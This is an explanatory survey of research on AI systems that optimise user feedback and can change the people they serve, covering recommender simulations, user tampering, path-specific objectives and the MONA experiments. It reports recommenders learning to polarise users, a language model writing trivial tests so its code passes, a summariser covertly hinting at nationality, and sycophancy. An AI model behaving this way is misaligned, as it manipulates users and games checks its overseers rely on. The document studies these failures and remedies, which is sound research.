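# When an AI system optimises a measure of its own user: how it can change the person it serves

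## What it means to optimise a measure of a person

Many AI systems learn from the reactions of the people who use them. Recommender systems, which pick the next video, song or post a person sees, learn from clicks and watching time. Companies tune chat assistants on thumbs-up ratings, and some health apps adjust their messages according to what raises a user's step count. The developer usually wants to improve something no one can record directly, such as a listener's satisfaction or a patient's fitness, so they record something close to it and have the software increase that number.

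The measure comes from a person, and people change, partly because of what the software shows them. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) gathers decades of research on how unsettled preferences are. Hunger alters how people weigh risks, people often come to like an option more after choosing it, and the wording of a question can shift the answer. A system scored on someone's reactions can therefore gain by pleasing that person or by changing how they react, and the score alone may not show which has happened.

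### States, signals and rewards

The *user state* is whatever in a person shapes how they react to the system, such as preferences, beliefs, mood and habits. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) call roughly the same thing a cognitive state in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Developers can't observe the user state directly, so they rely on a *user signal*, a recorded reaction such as a click, a thumbs-up or a further message, as evidence of it. When they build a system to maximise that signal, it becomes a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for what matters. A familiar proxy is *engagement*, which is how much people use a product, measured in clicks, time, messages or return visits.

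Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. At each step the system receives a description of the situation, takes an action, and receives a number called the *reward*. The rule that selects an action in each situation is the *policy*. The training procedure tries out actions, measures the reward that follows, and adjusts the policy so that actions that earned more reward become more likely, repeating this many times. The procedure itself does not distinguish good ways of earning reward from bad ones. In a music recommender, the action might be playing a song, and the reward might be 1 if the listener hears it out and 0 if they skip it. In a chat assistant, the action is a reply. People can't rate every reply by hand, so developers often train a second model, a *reward model*, to predict how people would rate a reply, and use its predictions as the reward.

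How far ahead the training looks is a design choice. In the standard set-up, as Murphy (2024) lays out in *Reinforcement Learning*, the policy aims at a sum of present and future rewards in which later ones count for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the present step, r₁ is the reward one step later, and so on, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after fifteen steps counts for about 0.86. With γ at 0, only the present reward counts, and the system is *myopic*. The *horizon* is the number of future steps that training takes into account.

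A longer horizon allows slower kinds of influence. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) observe in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that no recommender can make somebody addicted in one step, but a capable one that optimises over many steps could do so gradually. Myopic systems can also be harmful. A misleading headline earns its click immediately, and a system with a short horizon may still have later effects that it doesn't count. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) argues that chat assistants have this problem, because their training relies heavily on ratings and comparisons that capture immediate satisfaction, although repeated use can shape how people think, learn and relate to one another.

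### Three ways to raise a signal

A system can raise a signal about a person by serving the person's state as it is, by changing that state, or by exploiting ways the signal fails to reflect it.

A measure of a person can improve for different reasons, which are hard to tell apart from outside. In an invented example, a music app counts skipped songs and treats each skip as a sign of dislike. In January a listener skips four songs in ten. By June, after the app has trained on that count for months, the listener skips one in ten. Any of three changes could explain the same drop. The app may have learned the listener's taste and now be playing songs they like better. It may have played such a narrow range of similar songs for so long that the listener's taste has narrowed to match, and music that used to bore them by the third track no longer does. Or it may have started playing slow, quiet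 music late in the evening, so the listener falls asleep and stops skipping.

A second measurement, such as a prompt asking whether anyone is still listening, would detect the sleeping listener on the first night. A listener whose taste has narrowed is much harder to detect, because they are awake, enjoy the songs, and would say so if asked.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, describe a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by predicting better or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict. The researchers regard the second method, in many settings, as a form of cheating, because the algorithm has changed the task instead of solving it. They also describe a complication that appears only with many users. A media outlet that publishes inflammatory material may attract people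 with extreme views and drive moderate readers away, and this can improve a recommender's measured performance. Similarly, the music app's average skip rate would fall if the fussiest listeners cancelled their subscriptions, even if nobody's taste changed.

For chat models, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) separates *feedback gaming*, where a model exploits a flaw in what users reward, from *feedback tampering*, where it changes the user in a deeper and more lasting way, for instance by changing their values. Sycophancy, which means affirming a user's views or actions more than the facts or the user's interests warrant, can earn a thumbs-up by exploiting such a flaw, without changing the user. The boundary between gaming and tampering is not sharp. A listener who falls asleep to music also changes state briefly, but this counts as gaming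 because they want the same things from music the next morning. If a chatbot flatters someone every day for a year, what began as gaming may end up changing that person.

### Why this differs from an ordinary proxy failure

Proxies often fail without anyone's mind changing. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual pattern, over-optimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while users' actual satisfaction, which it stands for, improves for a while and then declines. This can be corrected because users' satisfaction remains an independent standard, and dissatisfied users can complain.

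Once the system can act on the user state, that standard is no longer independent, because the person being acted on is also the source of the score. In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) imagine an automated personal assistant that learns from its user's ratings. If it got the user hooked on addictive games, the user's preferences might become easier to predict and so easier to satisfy, and the ratings would rise. The user might never have agreed to this at the start, but might still give the assistant high ratings afterwards. Kumar and colleagues point out that standard reinforcement learning excludes such a case because it assumes that the system cannot interfere with its own feedback. A common model of online advertising makes an even simpler assumption. In the version Murphy presents, the advert shown affects whether the reader clicks but not the situation that follows, so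 the model leaves out any change the advert causes in the reader.

The problem is hardest when the changed person approves of the change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues give the example of a fictional user, Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any later request she makes for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries earns more reward than continually encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly and endorsing what happened, though her earlier self might have found it horrifying. The usual remedy for a bad proxy is to ask the user, but here the system has helped to shape the user's answer.

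Later approval can still be evidence that a change was good. Someone who has learned to enjoy difficult music, or has stopped drinking, is often right to trust their present judgement over their earlier one. But approval is evidence only to the extent that the person could have disapproved, and a system rewarded for approval has an incentive to prevent disapproval. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), on robots that adapt to their users, argues that manipulation works through outcomes such as engagement and acceptance. If a robot optimises those metrics, a good score on them doesn't show that it isn't manipulating its users.

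Researchers disagree to some extent about what kind of fault this is, and the classification affects which repairs are available. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) distinguish the intended reward, which would encourage the real task, from the observed reward, which the system receives. A system tampers when it interferes with the process that produces the observed reward. As a possible current example, they give the hypothesis that social media algorithms alter users' emotions to collect more likes. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) instead treats the user's preferences as part of how the world responds to the system, outside the reward function. On that view, several proposed repairs for reward tampering do not carry over, because they remove the system's reason to alter its own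 reward function, whereas here the system alters the user.

### Influence, incentive and manipulation

*Influence* is a difference between how the user state develops with the system and how it would have developed in a stated comparison case, the *baseline*. The term does not imply blame. An *incentive to influence* exists when changing the user state would raise the reward, whether or not the system has learned to do it.

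An AI system can have an incentive to influence its user without acting on it, a possibility that much argument about recommenders overlooks. Krueger and colleagues distinguish hidden incentives from revealed ones. An incentive is hidden if it is present but the learner behaves as if it were not. It is revealed if the learner would pick up the behaviour, at better than chance, given enough capacity and training. Even then, the learner may not pursue it. In the music app, the incentive to narrow a listener's taste is present if people with narrow tastes skip less. Training that counts only skips of the current song may keep that incentive hidden. It may be revealed if an engineer trains the app on skips over a longer horizon, or starts choosing between versions of the app by their skip rates after six months, even though the measure is still skips. The app might still fail to act on the incentive,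 because it lacks data or because playing better songs is easier.

A system can also influence a person without having an incentive to do so. An app that played songs at random would occasionally convert someone to a new genre, even though nothing in its design gave it an incentive to. Evidence of an incentive is therefore a reason to look for influence, but finding influence doesn't show what caused it.

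*Manipulation* is narrower than influence and far more disputed. Carroll, Chan and colleagues find that definitions of it draw on incentive, intent, covertness and harm, none of which is easy to measure. By intent they mean that the system's behaviour reflects some process of planning for its objective, which does not imply that the system is conscious. Covertness helps distinguish manipulation from persuasion and coercion. They call influence persuasion if the person knows about it and agrees to it, and coercion if the person knows about it but does not agree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise defines manipulation by the absence of full awareness or consent.

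Intent is the element that fits these systems least well. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) uses the term *social reward hacking* for an AI's use of social cues to shape a user's preferences and perceptions in ways that raise short-term rewards but harm long-term well-being. The paper suggests that this may be most worrying when neither the system nor the user intends it. That seems right for the music app, where a listener could lose half their taste in music without any person or program planning it.

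Carroll, Chan and colleagues argue that counting all intentional influence as manipulative, as some writers would, condemns too much. Software that orders maths exercises to help pupils learn faster has to change what they believe. People can also ask to be influenced, as when a listener wants an app to teach them to like jazz. According to *Responsible Personalisation*, influence can be ethically acceptable if it works towards what the user wants, happens in the open, and lets a user who understands it say no. The jazz app can meet all three conditions. The app that quietly narrows a listener's taste fails at least the condition of openness, and a listener who doesn't know about the narrowing can hardly refuse it.

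Before anyone can judge an influence, they have to establish that there was one, which requires a baseline for comparison. The person as they were at the beginning is a poor baseline, because people change anyway, and many changes are for the good, as when a news reader becomes better informed. The alternative is to ask how the person would have developed without the system, which requires specifying what "without" means. Carroll, Chan and colleagues list several candidates for a recommender: random recommendations, the newest items first, a competitor's product, or no platform at all. The choice can reverse the finding. Suppose the music listener's taste is narrower in June than in January. The app has narrowed it if the alternative was a friend who plays records at random from a large collection, but may have kept it broader than it would otherwise have been if the alternative was a radio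 station with forty songs in rotation. Carroll, Foote and colleagues use a system that does nothing as the baseline in their formal definition, but accept that "doing nothing" is hard to pin down in practice.

Four questions therefore apply to any system of this kind. The first is what quantity the system optimised, which is easy to answer for the music app. It is harder to say what changed in the person and compared with what, who could have noticed (the user, the company, or an outsider with access to the data), and what, if anything, reduced the influence.

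## Simulated recommenders that learn to change their users

In a simulation, researchers program both the users and the recommender. They know what the recommender optimises, can look up each user's preferences directly, and can run the same users again under a different recommender as a baseline. Nobody can do all of that on a live platform. But simulated users change only in the ways they were programmed to, so a simulation can show that a training method will produce a recommender that exploits a weakness in those users, but not that real people have the same weakness.

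Krueger and colleagues built three simulations of this kind to study what happens when an algorithm changes the data it later receives. They call such a change auto-induced distributional shift. It can be harmless or even intended, as when a collision-warning system changes its own data by preventing collisions. But the usual theory of supervised learning, in which a system learns to predict from labelled examples, assumes that earlier predictions do not affect later examples.

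The incentive to change the data exists only when that assumption fails, and the training method then either hides or reveals it. A learner might not pursue even a revealed incentive, so in a complicated system it is hard to tell whether the incentive is hidden or revealed. Krueger and colleagues therefore began with two tests simple enough that they could expect a learner to pursue any incentive its training revealed.

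### A bad prediction that pays off later

In the supervised test, the learner has no inputs and predicts two random numbers at each step, both with an average of zero. The second always has a variance of 1. The first normally has a variance of σ², but it is exactly 0 if the learner predicted more than 0.5 for the second number on the previous step. The learner's score is its squared error, and the intended solution is to predict 0 for both numbers.

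If the learner predicts p for the second number, its expected squared error on that number is 1 + p². Predicting just above 0.5 instead of 0 therefore adds about 0.25 to the expected error, but it makes the first number perfectly predictable at the next step, which removes an expected error of σ². A learner that always predicts 0 for the first number and just over 0.5 for the second has a total expected error of about 1.25 per step, compared with 1 + σ² for one that always predicts 0 for both. The worse prediction lowers total error in the long run whenever σ² is above 0.25, even though it always raises the error on the step when the learner makes it. A recommender would face the same trade-off if a slightly worse recommendation today made the user easier to predict tomorrow.

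Plain gradient descent passes this test. At every step it moves each prediction in the direction that reduces the current error, and for the second prediction that direction is always towards 0. The reduction in error on the first number comes one step later, and the procedure doesn't trace it back to the prediction that caused it.

Krueger and colleagues then added a second layer of training around the same learner. They used population-based training, a method for tuning a system's settings automatically, in which many learners train in parallel. At regular intervals, the procedure ranks the learners by recent performance, still measured by squared error. It replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and makes small random changes to the copies' settings. A learner that happens to be predicting above 0.5 has been getting first numbers that are easy to predict, so it ranks higher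 and its copies spread through the population.

Learners trained by gradient descent alone almost never showed the unwanted behaviour, while large populations under population-based training often did. The researchers tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 learners. Larger populations are more likely to contain an extreme learner that ranks highly enough to be selected, and shorter intervals between rankings allow more rounds of selection. A company does something loosely similar when it runs several versions of a product and keeps the one whose users respond best, even if its engineers trained every version only on immediate clicks.

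### Playing against one's own past

The second test trains a reinforcement learning agent on a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which it plays against its own previous move. The rewards are as follows.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting raises an agent's reward by 0.5 in the current round and lowers it by 1 in the next. An agent that always defects therefore gets −0.5 per round, and one that always cooperates gets 0. The researchers set γ, the weight on future rewards, to 0, so a myopic agent should defect. An agent that cooperates fails this test, because it has learned to give up reward now to improve the situation it will face later.

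Agents trained without the second layer defected. Under population-based training with large populations, many cooperated, and some did so even when the procedure re-ranked them after every step. Looking further ahead can't explain that result, so Krueger and colleagues suggest that correlation also contributes. An agent that is cooperating now probably cooperated in the last round too, which raises its present reward, so its current policy ranks higher because of its earlier move.

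They checked this with Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings, again with γ at 0 but with no second layer. An agent that mostly repeats its last action mostly receives two of the rewards in the table, −0.5 for defecting after defecting and 0 for cooperating after cooperating, so cooperation can look as good as defection. In 10 of 30 runs the agent cooperated most of the time, and the habit showed no sign of fading in much longer runs. The effect depended on a first state of "cooperate" and one planted memory of a bad result from defecting. Without those, the agents always learned to defect. Even so, setting γ to 0 evidently does not guarantee a myopic system.

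The researchers' remedy, *context swapping*, moves each learner to a new copy of the environment after every step. With N learners and N copies, learner i works in copy (i + t) mod N at step t. If a learner makes its environment easier, the next learner to arrive there benefits and rises in the ranking instead. Context swapping reduced the failures in both tests to nearly the level of learners without the second layer, and every Q-learning run passed. The main exception was the smallest population with the shortest interval, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

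### Readers who drift towards what they see

Krueger and colleagues' third simulation models a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Each reader type has a loyalty, which determines how often its readers visit, and a set of interests, which determines how likely they are to choose each type of article. When a reader arrives, the recommender puts one article at the top, and the reader picks something to read. The reader type's loyalty then rises by 0.03 times its interest in the top article's type, and that interest rises by 0.003. The program then rescales the interests, so a gain for one type of article lowers the others.

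The loyalty rule represents self-selection, in which a site keeps the people it suits. The interest rule is inspired by the illusory truth effect, the finding that people are more likely to believe a claim they have encountered before. The recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict which article a reader will choose.

With population-based training, the networks became accurate sooner, and readers' interests changed faster and further. The mix of readers also changed faster, typically collapsing to a single type within a few hundred steps.

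Some of this drift would happen under any recommender, because the simulation makes readers more interested in whatever they are shown. A more accurate recommender might also cause more drift by showing each reader's favourite topic more often. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared networks at the same level of accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, the networks with population-based training had caused more change than the others, and at low accuracy they had caused less. The researchers conclude that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive that population-based training reveals. The pattern held as long as the site began with a roughly even mix of readers and loyalty changed faster than interests, so it isn't general even within this simulation.

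Context swapping did not help here. In the two simple tests, every copy of the environment presents the same problem, so a learner loses nothing by moving between copies. The copies of the news site start with identical readers but diverge. One may end up full of sports readers and another full of politics readers, so the best recommendations for one are wrong for the other. Swapping mainly slowed learning in networks without population-based training, and it did not significantly change the drift in networks with it.

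Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) reran the same environment in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* and pointed out another weakness of swapping. Each learner eventually returns to a copy it has already worked in, where it can still benefit from changes it made earlier, so swapping weakens the incentive without removing it. In their runs, interests drifted less at first because swapping slowed the learning. Later, swapping made the networks more accurate by keeping them from fitting one audience too closely, and interests ended up drifting more than they did without swapping.

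### Finding the incentive in a diagram

These experiments detect an incentive by training a system and watching it. A *causal influence diagram* can reveal a possible incentive before the system is trained. Its arrows show what affects what, with squares for the system's decisions, circles for other variables and diamonds for rewards. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) showed how to work out from the arrows alone which variables a system could have an incentive to observe and which to control.

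Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Charles Evans drew such a diagram for a news recommender in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. S is the record of the system's recommendations and the user's clicks, A is the next recommendation, R is the reward, and θ is the user's opinions and interests, which the system never observes. The numbers mark time steps.

- S₁ ⇢ A₁: the recommender chooses an article using the record so far. The dashed arrow means that one variable informs a decision.
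- S₁ → S₂ and A₁ → S₂: the new record is the old one plus the latest article and what the user did with it.
- S₁ → R₁ and S₂ → R₁: comparing the two records shows whether the user clicked, which fixes the reward.
- θ₁ → S₂: the user's opinions affect whether they click.
- A₁ → θ₂: what the user reads can change their opinions.

Kasirzadeh and Evans explain that the diagram needs θ because something outside the record of a user's clicks affects the next click. They give the example of two students who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. One is interested in politics, while the other clicked because friends appear in the cover photos. The first student is probably more likely to click on an article about federal politics, even though their records are identical.

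Following the arrows from a decision to a reward shows the possible incentives, because the system might gain by controlling any variable along the way. The intended path is A₁ → S₂ → R₁, in which the system recommends an article that the user will click on. The diagram also contains A₁ → θ₂ → S₃ → R₂, in which the system recommends an article that changes the user's opinions, so that the user is more likely to click on the next one. Kasirzadeh and Evans call this *user tampering*.

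The arrows show only that the second route exists. Whether using it raises the system's expected reward depends on how strongly articles change opinions and how much a changed user clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore call user tampering learnable if the system can raise its expected reward by changing the user's opinions. They say that a system exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one it would have made after the same training in a world where articles could not change opinions. This baseline is precise, but such a world can only be simulated.

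### The recommender that shows people the other side

Kasirzadeh and Evans then built a simulation to see whether a recommender would learn to tamper with its user. The recommender shows a user 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a reward of 1 for every click. The "strong left" user starts with a 0.4 chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 0.1 chance for each of the others. The "moderate left" user starts at 0.3 for left, 0.25 for centre and 0.1 for right, and the "centrist" user starts at 0.4 for centre and 0.2 for each of the others. Two right-wing users mirror the left-wing ones.

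The users change in only one way. When a left-wing or right-wing user sees an article from the opposing side, their chance of clicking on their own side's articles is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1, though the chance can't rise above 0.75. The rule is a crude simplification of field evidence that heavy exposure to opposing views on social media can make people more polarised.

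An example with invented numbers shows why tampering might increase clicks. A strong-left user who saw only left-wing articles would click on about 12 of the 30. If eight right-wing articles brought that user to the ceiling, the recommender would get about 0.8 clicks from those eight and 16.5 from the remaining 22, or about 17 in total.

The recommender was trained by Q-learning with a discount factor (γ) of 0.999, so rewards from all 30 articles counted almost equally. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose the basic, tabular form of Q-learning over the deep version common in industry because in theory it converges on the best policy, whereas a deep version might happen to settle on a harmless one. They then tested the learned policy over 10,000 episodes for each user.

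With left-wing users, the recommender spent most of the first quarter showing left-wing and centrist articles, which allowed it to identify the type of user. In the second quarter it mainly showed right-wing articles, although these users rarely clicked on them. For the second half it switched to left-wing articles, which the users now clicked on more often. Right-wing users got the reverse. Centrists, whom nothing in the simulation could polarise, mostly got centrist articles throughout. The recommender used the same strategies with four kinds of user that it had not encountered in training. Its different treatment of centrists is good evidence that it was responding to the causal rule rather than simply favouring one kind of article.

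The researchers also ran a simple comparison policy, which recommended ten articles at random and then stuck with whichever source had the best click rate. Its total was similar to the trained recommender's. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because repeated training still converged on the unsafe policy when a safer one did nearly as well. But the simple policy also polarises left-wing and right-wing users, since about three of its ten random articles come from the opposing side. We therefore can't tell from the similar totals how much the recommender gained over a policy with no polarising effect at all.

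### Why remedies for reward tampering don't carry over

Kasirzadeh and Evans find that most proposed remedies for reward tampering assume uninformativity, which means that the hidden quantity the reward is supposed to reflect has no effect on the next state. In the diagram, this assumption would require deleting the arrow θ₁ → S₂. But clicks carry information about the user only because of that arrow. A designer could delete it only by keeping clicks out of the record, and then the recommender would have nothing to learn from.

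One proposal would work in principle. The designer models the user's preferences at the start, freezes the model, and rewards the recommender for the clicks the model predicts instead of the clicks the user makes. The recommender then gains no reward by changing the user. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that nobody knows how to make the model detailed enough, or how to update it for changes the recommender didn't cause. If a user became interested in politics for their own reasons, a recommender using the old model would still show them very little political content.

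### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt's method is a more flexible version of the frozen model. They divide the world into ordinary state and *delicate* state, which is hard to write a reward for and easy to damage by deliberate action. Political beliefs are delicate because a designer can hardly specify which beliefs a user ought to have, and a system that set out to change them could do harm. A reader's loyalty to a news site might be ordinary state, on the view that a site may fairly win loyalty by giving good service.

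Ordinary training scores an action a by U(a, Z(a)), where U is the total reward and Z(a) is the way the delicate state develops after that action. A *path-specific objective* replaces this with

U(a, Z(ā))

where ā is a default action. The action keeps its usual effects on everything else, but for scoring purposes the delicate state develops as it would have done under the default. In the diagram, this cuts the arrows that lead from the action into the delicate state. The person can still change in reality, but the system gets no credit for changing them.

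Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way gives a reward of 1. The short way gives 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push that person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and gets 10. A path-specific objective can hold the person's position fixed, so that the calculation treats the short way as blocked even if the agent pushes. Pushing then has no value, and the agent takes the long way for a reward of 1.

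The agent still responds to where the person is, so if the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short path. When the researchers made the agent act at random 10% of the time, it occasionally pushed the person in by accident and then took the short path, which raised its average reward to 1.43. A recommender trained like this could adapt to a reader who had taken up politics independently, which a permanently frozen model could not do.

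The designer has to decide what would have happened by default. Farquhar and colleagues offer three options: simulate the delicate state under some trusted policy, apply a rule for how it tends to change by itself, or hold it at a fixed value. They tried all three in Krueger and colleagues' news environment, with readers' interests as the delicate state. The trusted policy recommended articles at random, the rule slightly strengthened each reader's interest in their favourite topic at each step, and the last option kept interests at their starting values.

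All three versions reduced the drift in interests compared with ordinary population-based training, and the random policy reduced it slightly more than the other two. Accuracy was about the same, and training took less than 15% longer. The researchers had not marked readers' loyalty as delicate, so it changed as fast as before, as they intended.

Yet interests drifted. Even a recommender that chose every article at random caused some drift, because in this environment readers come to like whatever they see. An accurate recommender shows the same topics repeatedly, so it causes more drift, even when it gains nothing from that drift. Removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate state is also *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. The paper compares a state that is both delicate and stable to a puzzle box, which opens easily under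 the right pressure but stays shut when used as a mallet.

Whether people's preferences are like that is an open question. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already live among influences pulling in many directions. They also describe a case where this stability would fail. If the articles that most interest people with a certain outlook also happen to radicalise them, a system whose only objective is to interest its readers will radicalise them anyway. Carroll and colleagues define an incentive to influence more broadly, partly to cover effects like this, which would usually count as accidental side effects under the definition behind causal influence diagrams.

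The designer also needs a correct causal diagram and some way of observing the delicate state, which is difficult if it consists of beliefs. Beyond a single time step, experiments cannot measure the quantity the method needs, because the same reader would have to see an article and also develop as if they hadn't. The designer has to calculate it in a simulation, which requires a good model of how people change. Someone must also make the moral choice of which parts of a person count as delicate.

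### Tests on more realistic systems

All of these simulations are toy worlds designed so that the effect could appear. Krueger and colleagues describe their simulated news site as extremely crude, and Kasirzadeh and Evans trained their recommender on five user profiles. No published work since 2025 appears to have tested for user tampering, or tried path-specific objectives, on a realistic recommender.

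In the nearest recent test, reported in *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model from 2024, to write test cases for a programming problem and then write code that passes them. The first step earned reward for valid, correct tests, and the second for the share of tests that the code passed. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, such as tests that all had the same right answer, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. It earned high reward but performed poorly on a separate set of good tests. As in Krueger and colleagues' first test, an early action made later success easier to obtain, but here the model altered a set of tests rather than a person.

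MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Each step is trained only on its own reward, so any foresight has to come from an overseer who judges in advance whether the step looks useful. When both versions were trained on the same rewards, the myopic one scored lower on the measured reward and higher on the separate tests.

The protection depends on basing approval on whether a plan seems good, not on how it turned out. In another of the experiments, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality and then made a decision from the summary alone. When the researchers based approval on the decisions that a frozen model then made, the summarising model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) examines how the protection weakens as approval comes to depend more on outcomes. Keeping outcomes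 out of approval is awkward for a recommender, because what the user does next is the easiest evidence to get of whether a recommendation was good. MONA also does nothing about harmful actions that are rewarded immediately, such as a sycophantic reply.

Language models can also change their own training data without changing any user. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee point out in *Alignment Tampering* that people rate replies the model wrote, so the model affects which replies they can choose between. The ratings record which of two replies a person preferred but not why, so training can amplify an unwanted habit that happened to accompany the preferred replies.

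Newer recommender simulations are more detailed, but most don't test whether a recommender learns to change its users. *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation* (2026) trains a recommender on simulated users built from two real datasets, with up to 20 interactions per session, and measures satisfaction and filter bubbles. Other researchers use language models to simulate the users of a social network. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) reviews studies that mainly compare one recommendation rule with another. These comparisons can show whether a rule influences users, but not whether a recommender would learn to influence them.

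Results from deployed systems usually measure engagement. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), live tests of components of YouTube's reinforcement-learning recommender changed watch time by less than 1%. Watch time doesn't show whether users' tastes changed.

Researchers experimenting on a live platform would also have to estimate users' interests from their behaviour. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) analyses a field experiment in which a platform temporarily boosted certain videos late at night. Users' reactions to the boosted videos could enter the training data and alter what the platform recommended after the boost ended. If those users later watched more videos of that kind, the boost might have changed their taste or shown the recommender a taste they already had. In Krueger and colleagues' simulation, a researcher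 can find out which happened by printing out the readers' interests.

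## Forecasting how a recommender will shift preferences

A company that runs a live platform has a record of what it showed users and what they chose, but it can't observe their interests directly. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed using such records to forecast, before deployment, how a new recommender would change users' preferences. The company could then compare candidate recommenders by the shifts they would cause, and train one to avoid the shifts that look most worrying.

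In the simulations described so far, researchers wrote the rules of preference change by hand. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2024) reviews several more models of this kind. In some, people gradually come to prefer whatever they see, while in others they grow to like content that fits their existing views and reject the rest. A recommender that is harmless under one rule may be harmful under another, which is a good reason to learn the rule from data.

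Ignoring preference change can make a safeguard useless. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024) adds a penalty for harmful content to a recommender's objective. If the model treats preferences as fixed, the list that gets the most clicks is also the least harmful one, so the penalty doesn't change what the recommender shows.

### Inferring preferences from choices

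The model represents a user's preferences at step t as a list of numbers, the vector uₜ, and each item as a vector x of the same length. The user's engagement with an item is the product of the two:

engagement = uₜ · x

In an invented example, two numbers describe each listener's preferences and each song, the first for jazz and the second for pop. A listener with preferences (0.8, 0.6) hears a pure pop song, (0, 1). Their engagement is 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 1, or 0.6.

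At each step the recommender shows a list of items, s, and the user picks one. A choice rule links the pick to the user's preferences:

P(x | s, u) ∝ P(x in s) · exp(β u · x)

A user is more likely to pick a type of item if the list contains more of it and if it suits them better. The number β sets how consistently they pick what suits them. At 0, they pick from the list at random, and at high values they nearly always pick what suits them best. Carroll and colleagues assume that the designer knows this rule, but they don't assume any rule for how preferences change.

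They train a neural network to fill that gap. The network takes the lists and choices so far and produces a probability distribution over the user's next preferences. The choice rule combines that distribution with the next list to predict what the user will pick. Training compares the prediction with the actual pick and adjusts the network. This doesn't require data on the user's true preferences, because training checks the network's estimates through the choices they predict. To keep predicting well from one step to the next, the network also has to learn how preferences change.

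The trained network can then help simulate how a user would respond to a recommender that no one has used. It estimates the user's next preferences, the new recommender supplies a list, and the program draws a choice at random from the predicted probabilities. The program adds that list and choice to the record as if they had happened, then repeats the cycle. Each run produces one possible future, and the forecast is the average over many runs.

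Forecasting from today has a drawback, because the old recommender may already have changed the users in the data. The researchers therefore train two more networks. One estimates a user's initial preferences from their later behaviour. The other uses those preferences to estimate how the same user would have developed if a different recommender had served them from the first day.

### Distance from a safe shift

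A forecast does not say whether a shift is bad, and Carroll and colleagues don't try to define a bad one. They name a few shifts that they consider unlikely to cause trouble, which they call *safe shifts*, and measure how far a recommender departs from them:

D = Σₜ E[xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ]

Here xₜ is the item the user picks under the new recommender, uₜ is what their preferences have become, and uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ is what their preferences would have been under the safe shift. E denotes an average over possible futures. The formula measures how much less the user would have engaged with the chosen items if their preferences had followed the safe shift.

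Suppose months of pop have moved the listener's taste from (0.8, 0.6) to (0, 1), so the pop song now scores 1. If the safe shift is no change, the song would have scored 0.6, so it adds 0.4 to the distance. If the listener's taste would have moved to (0.6, 0.8) anyway, the song would have scored 0.8, so it adds only 0.2.

The measure misses some changes in preferences because it counts a change only to the extent that the change affects the value of the items the user picked. If the app never plays opera and the listener loses all interest in it, the distance stays at zero.

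The researchers first consider using the user's initial preferences as the baseline for safe shifts, a choice they call very crude. A system that only minimised the distance from those preferences would try to keep people as they were.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model what can happen when a system anchors people to their past. Each simulated person has values V and an AI assistant with a stored model of those values, M. At each step, the assistant pulls the person towards M with strength α, and experience pulls them with strength w towards E, the values that best fit current conditions. M also moves a fraction λ of the way towards V. If conditions change at a steady speed v, and the person has no neighbours and no random changes of mind, these equations imply that the person trails behind conditions by

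(v / w) × (1 + α / λ)

An assistant whose pull α equals its updating rate λ doubles the lag. The lag grows without limit as λ approaches 0, which corresponds to holding people to their initial preferences. The person may not notice, because in this model people use an assistant more when its picture of them matches their values, even if both are out of date. The model assumes that people are better off when their values fit their circumstances, which isn't always true.

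The second candidate is the *natural preference shift*. Ideally, this is how someone's preferences would develop if they could see and take in all the available content and decided for themselves what to attend to. Nobody can collect data on such a person, so the researchers substitute a user whose recommender picks at random. Carroll, Foote and colleagues later included a version of this idea among eight possible objectives for a system whose user changes over time.

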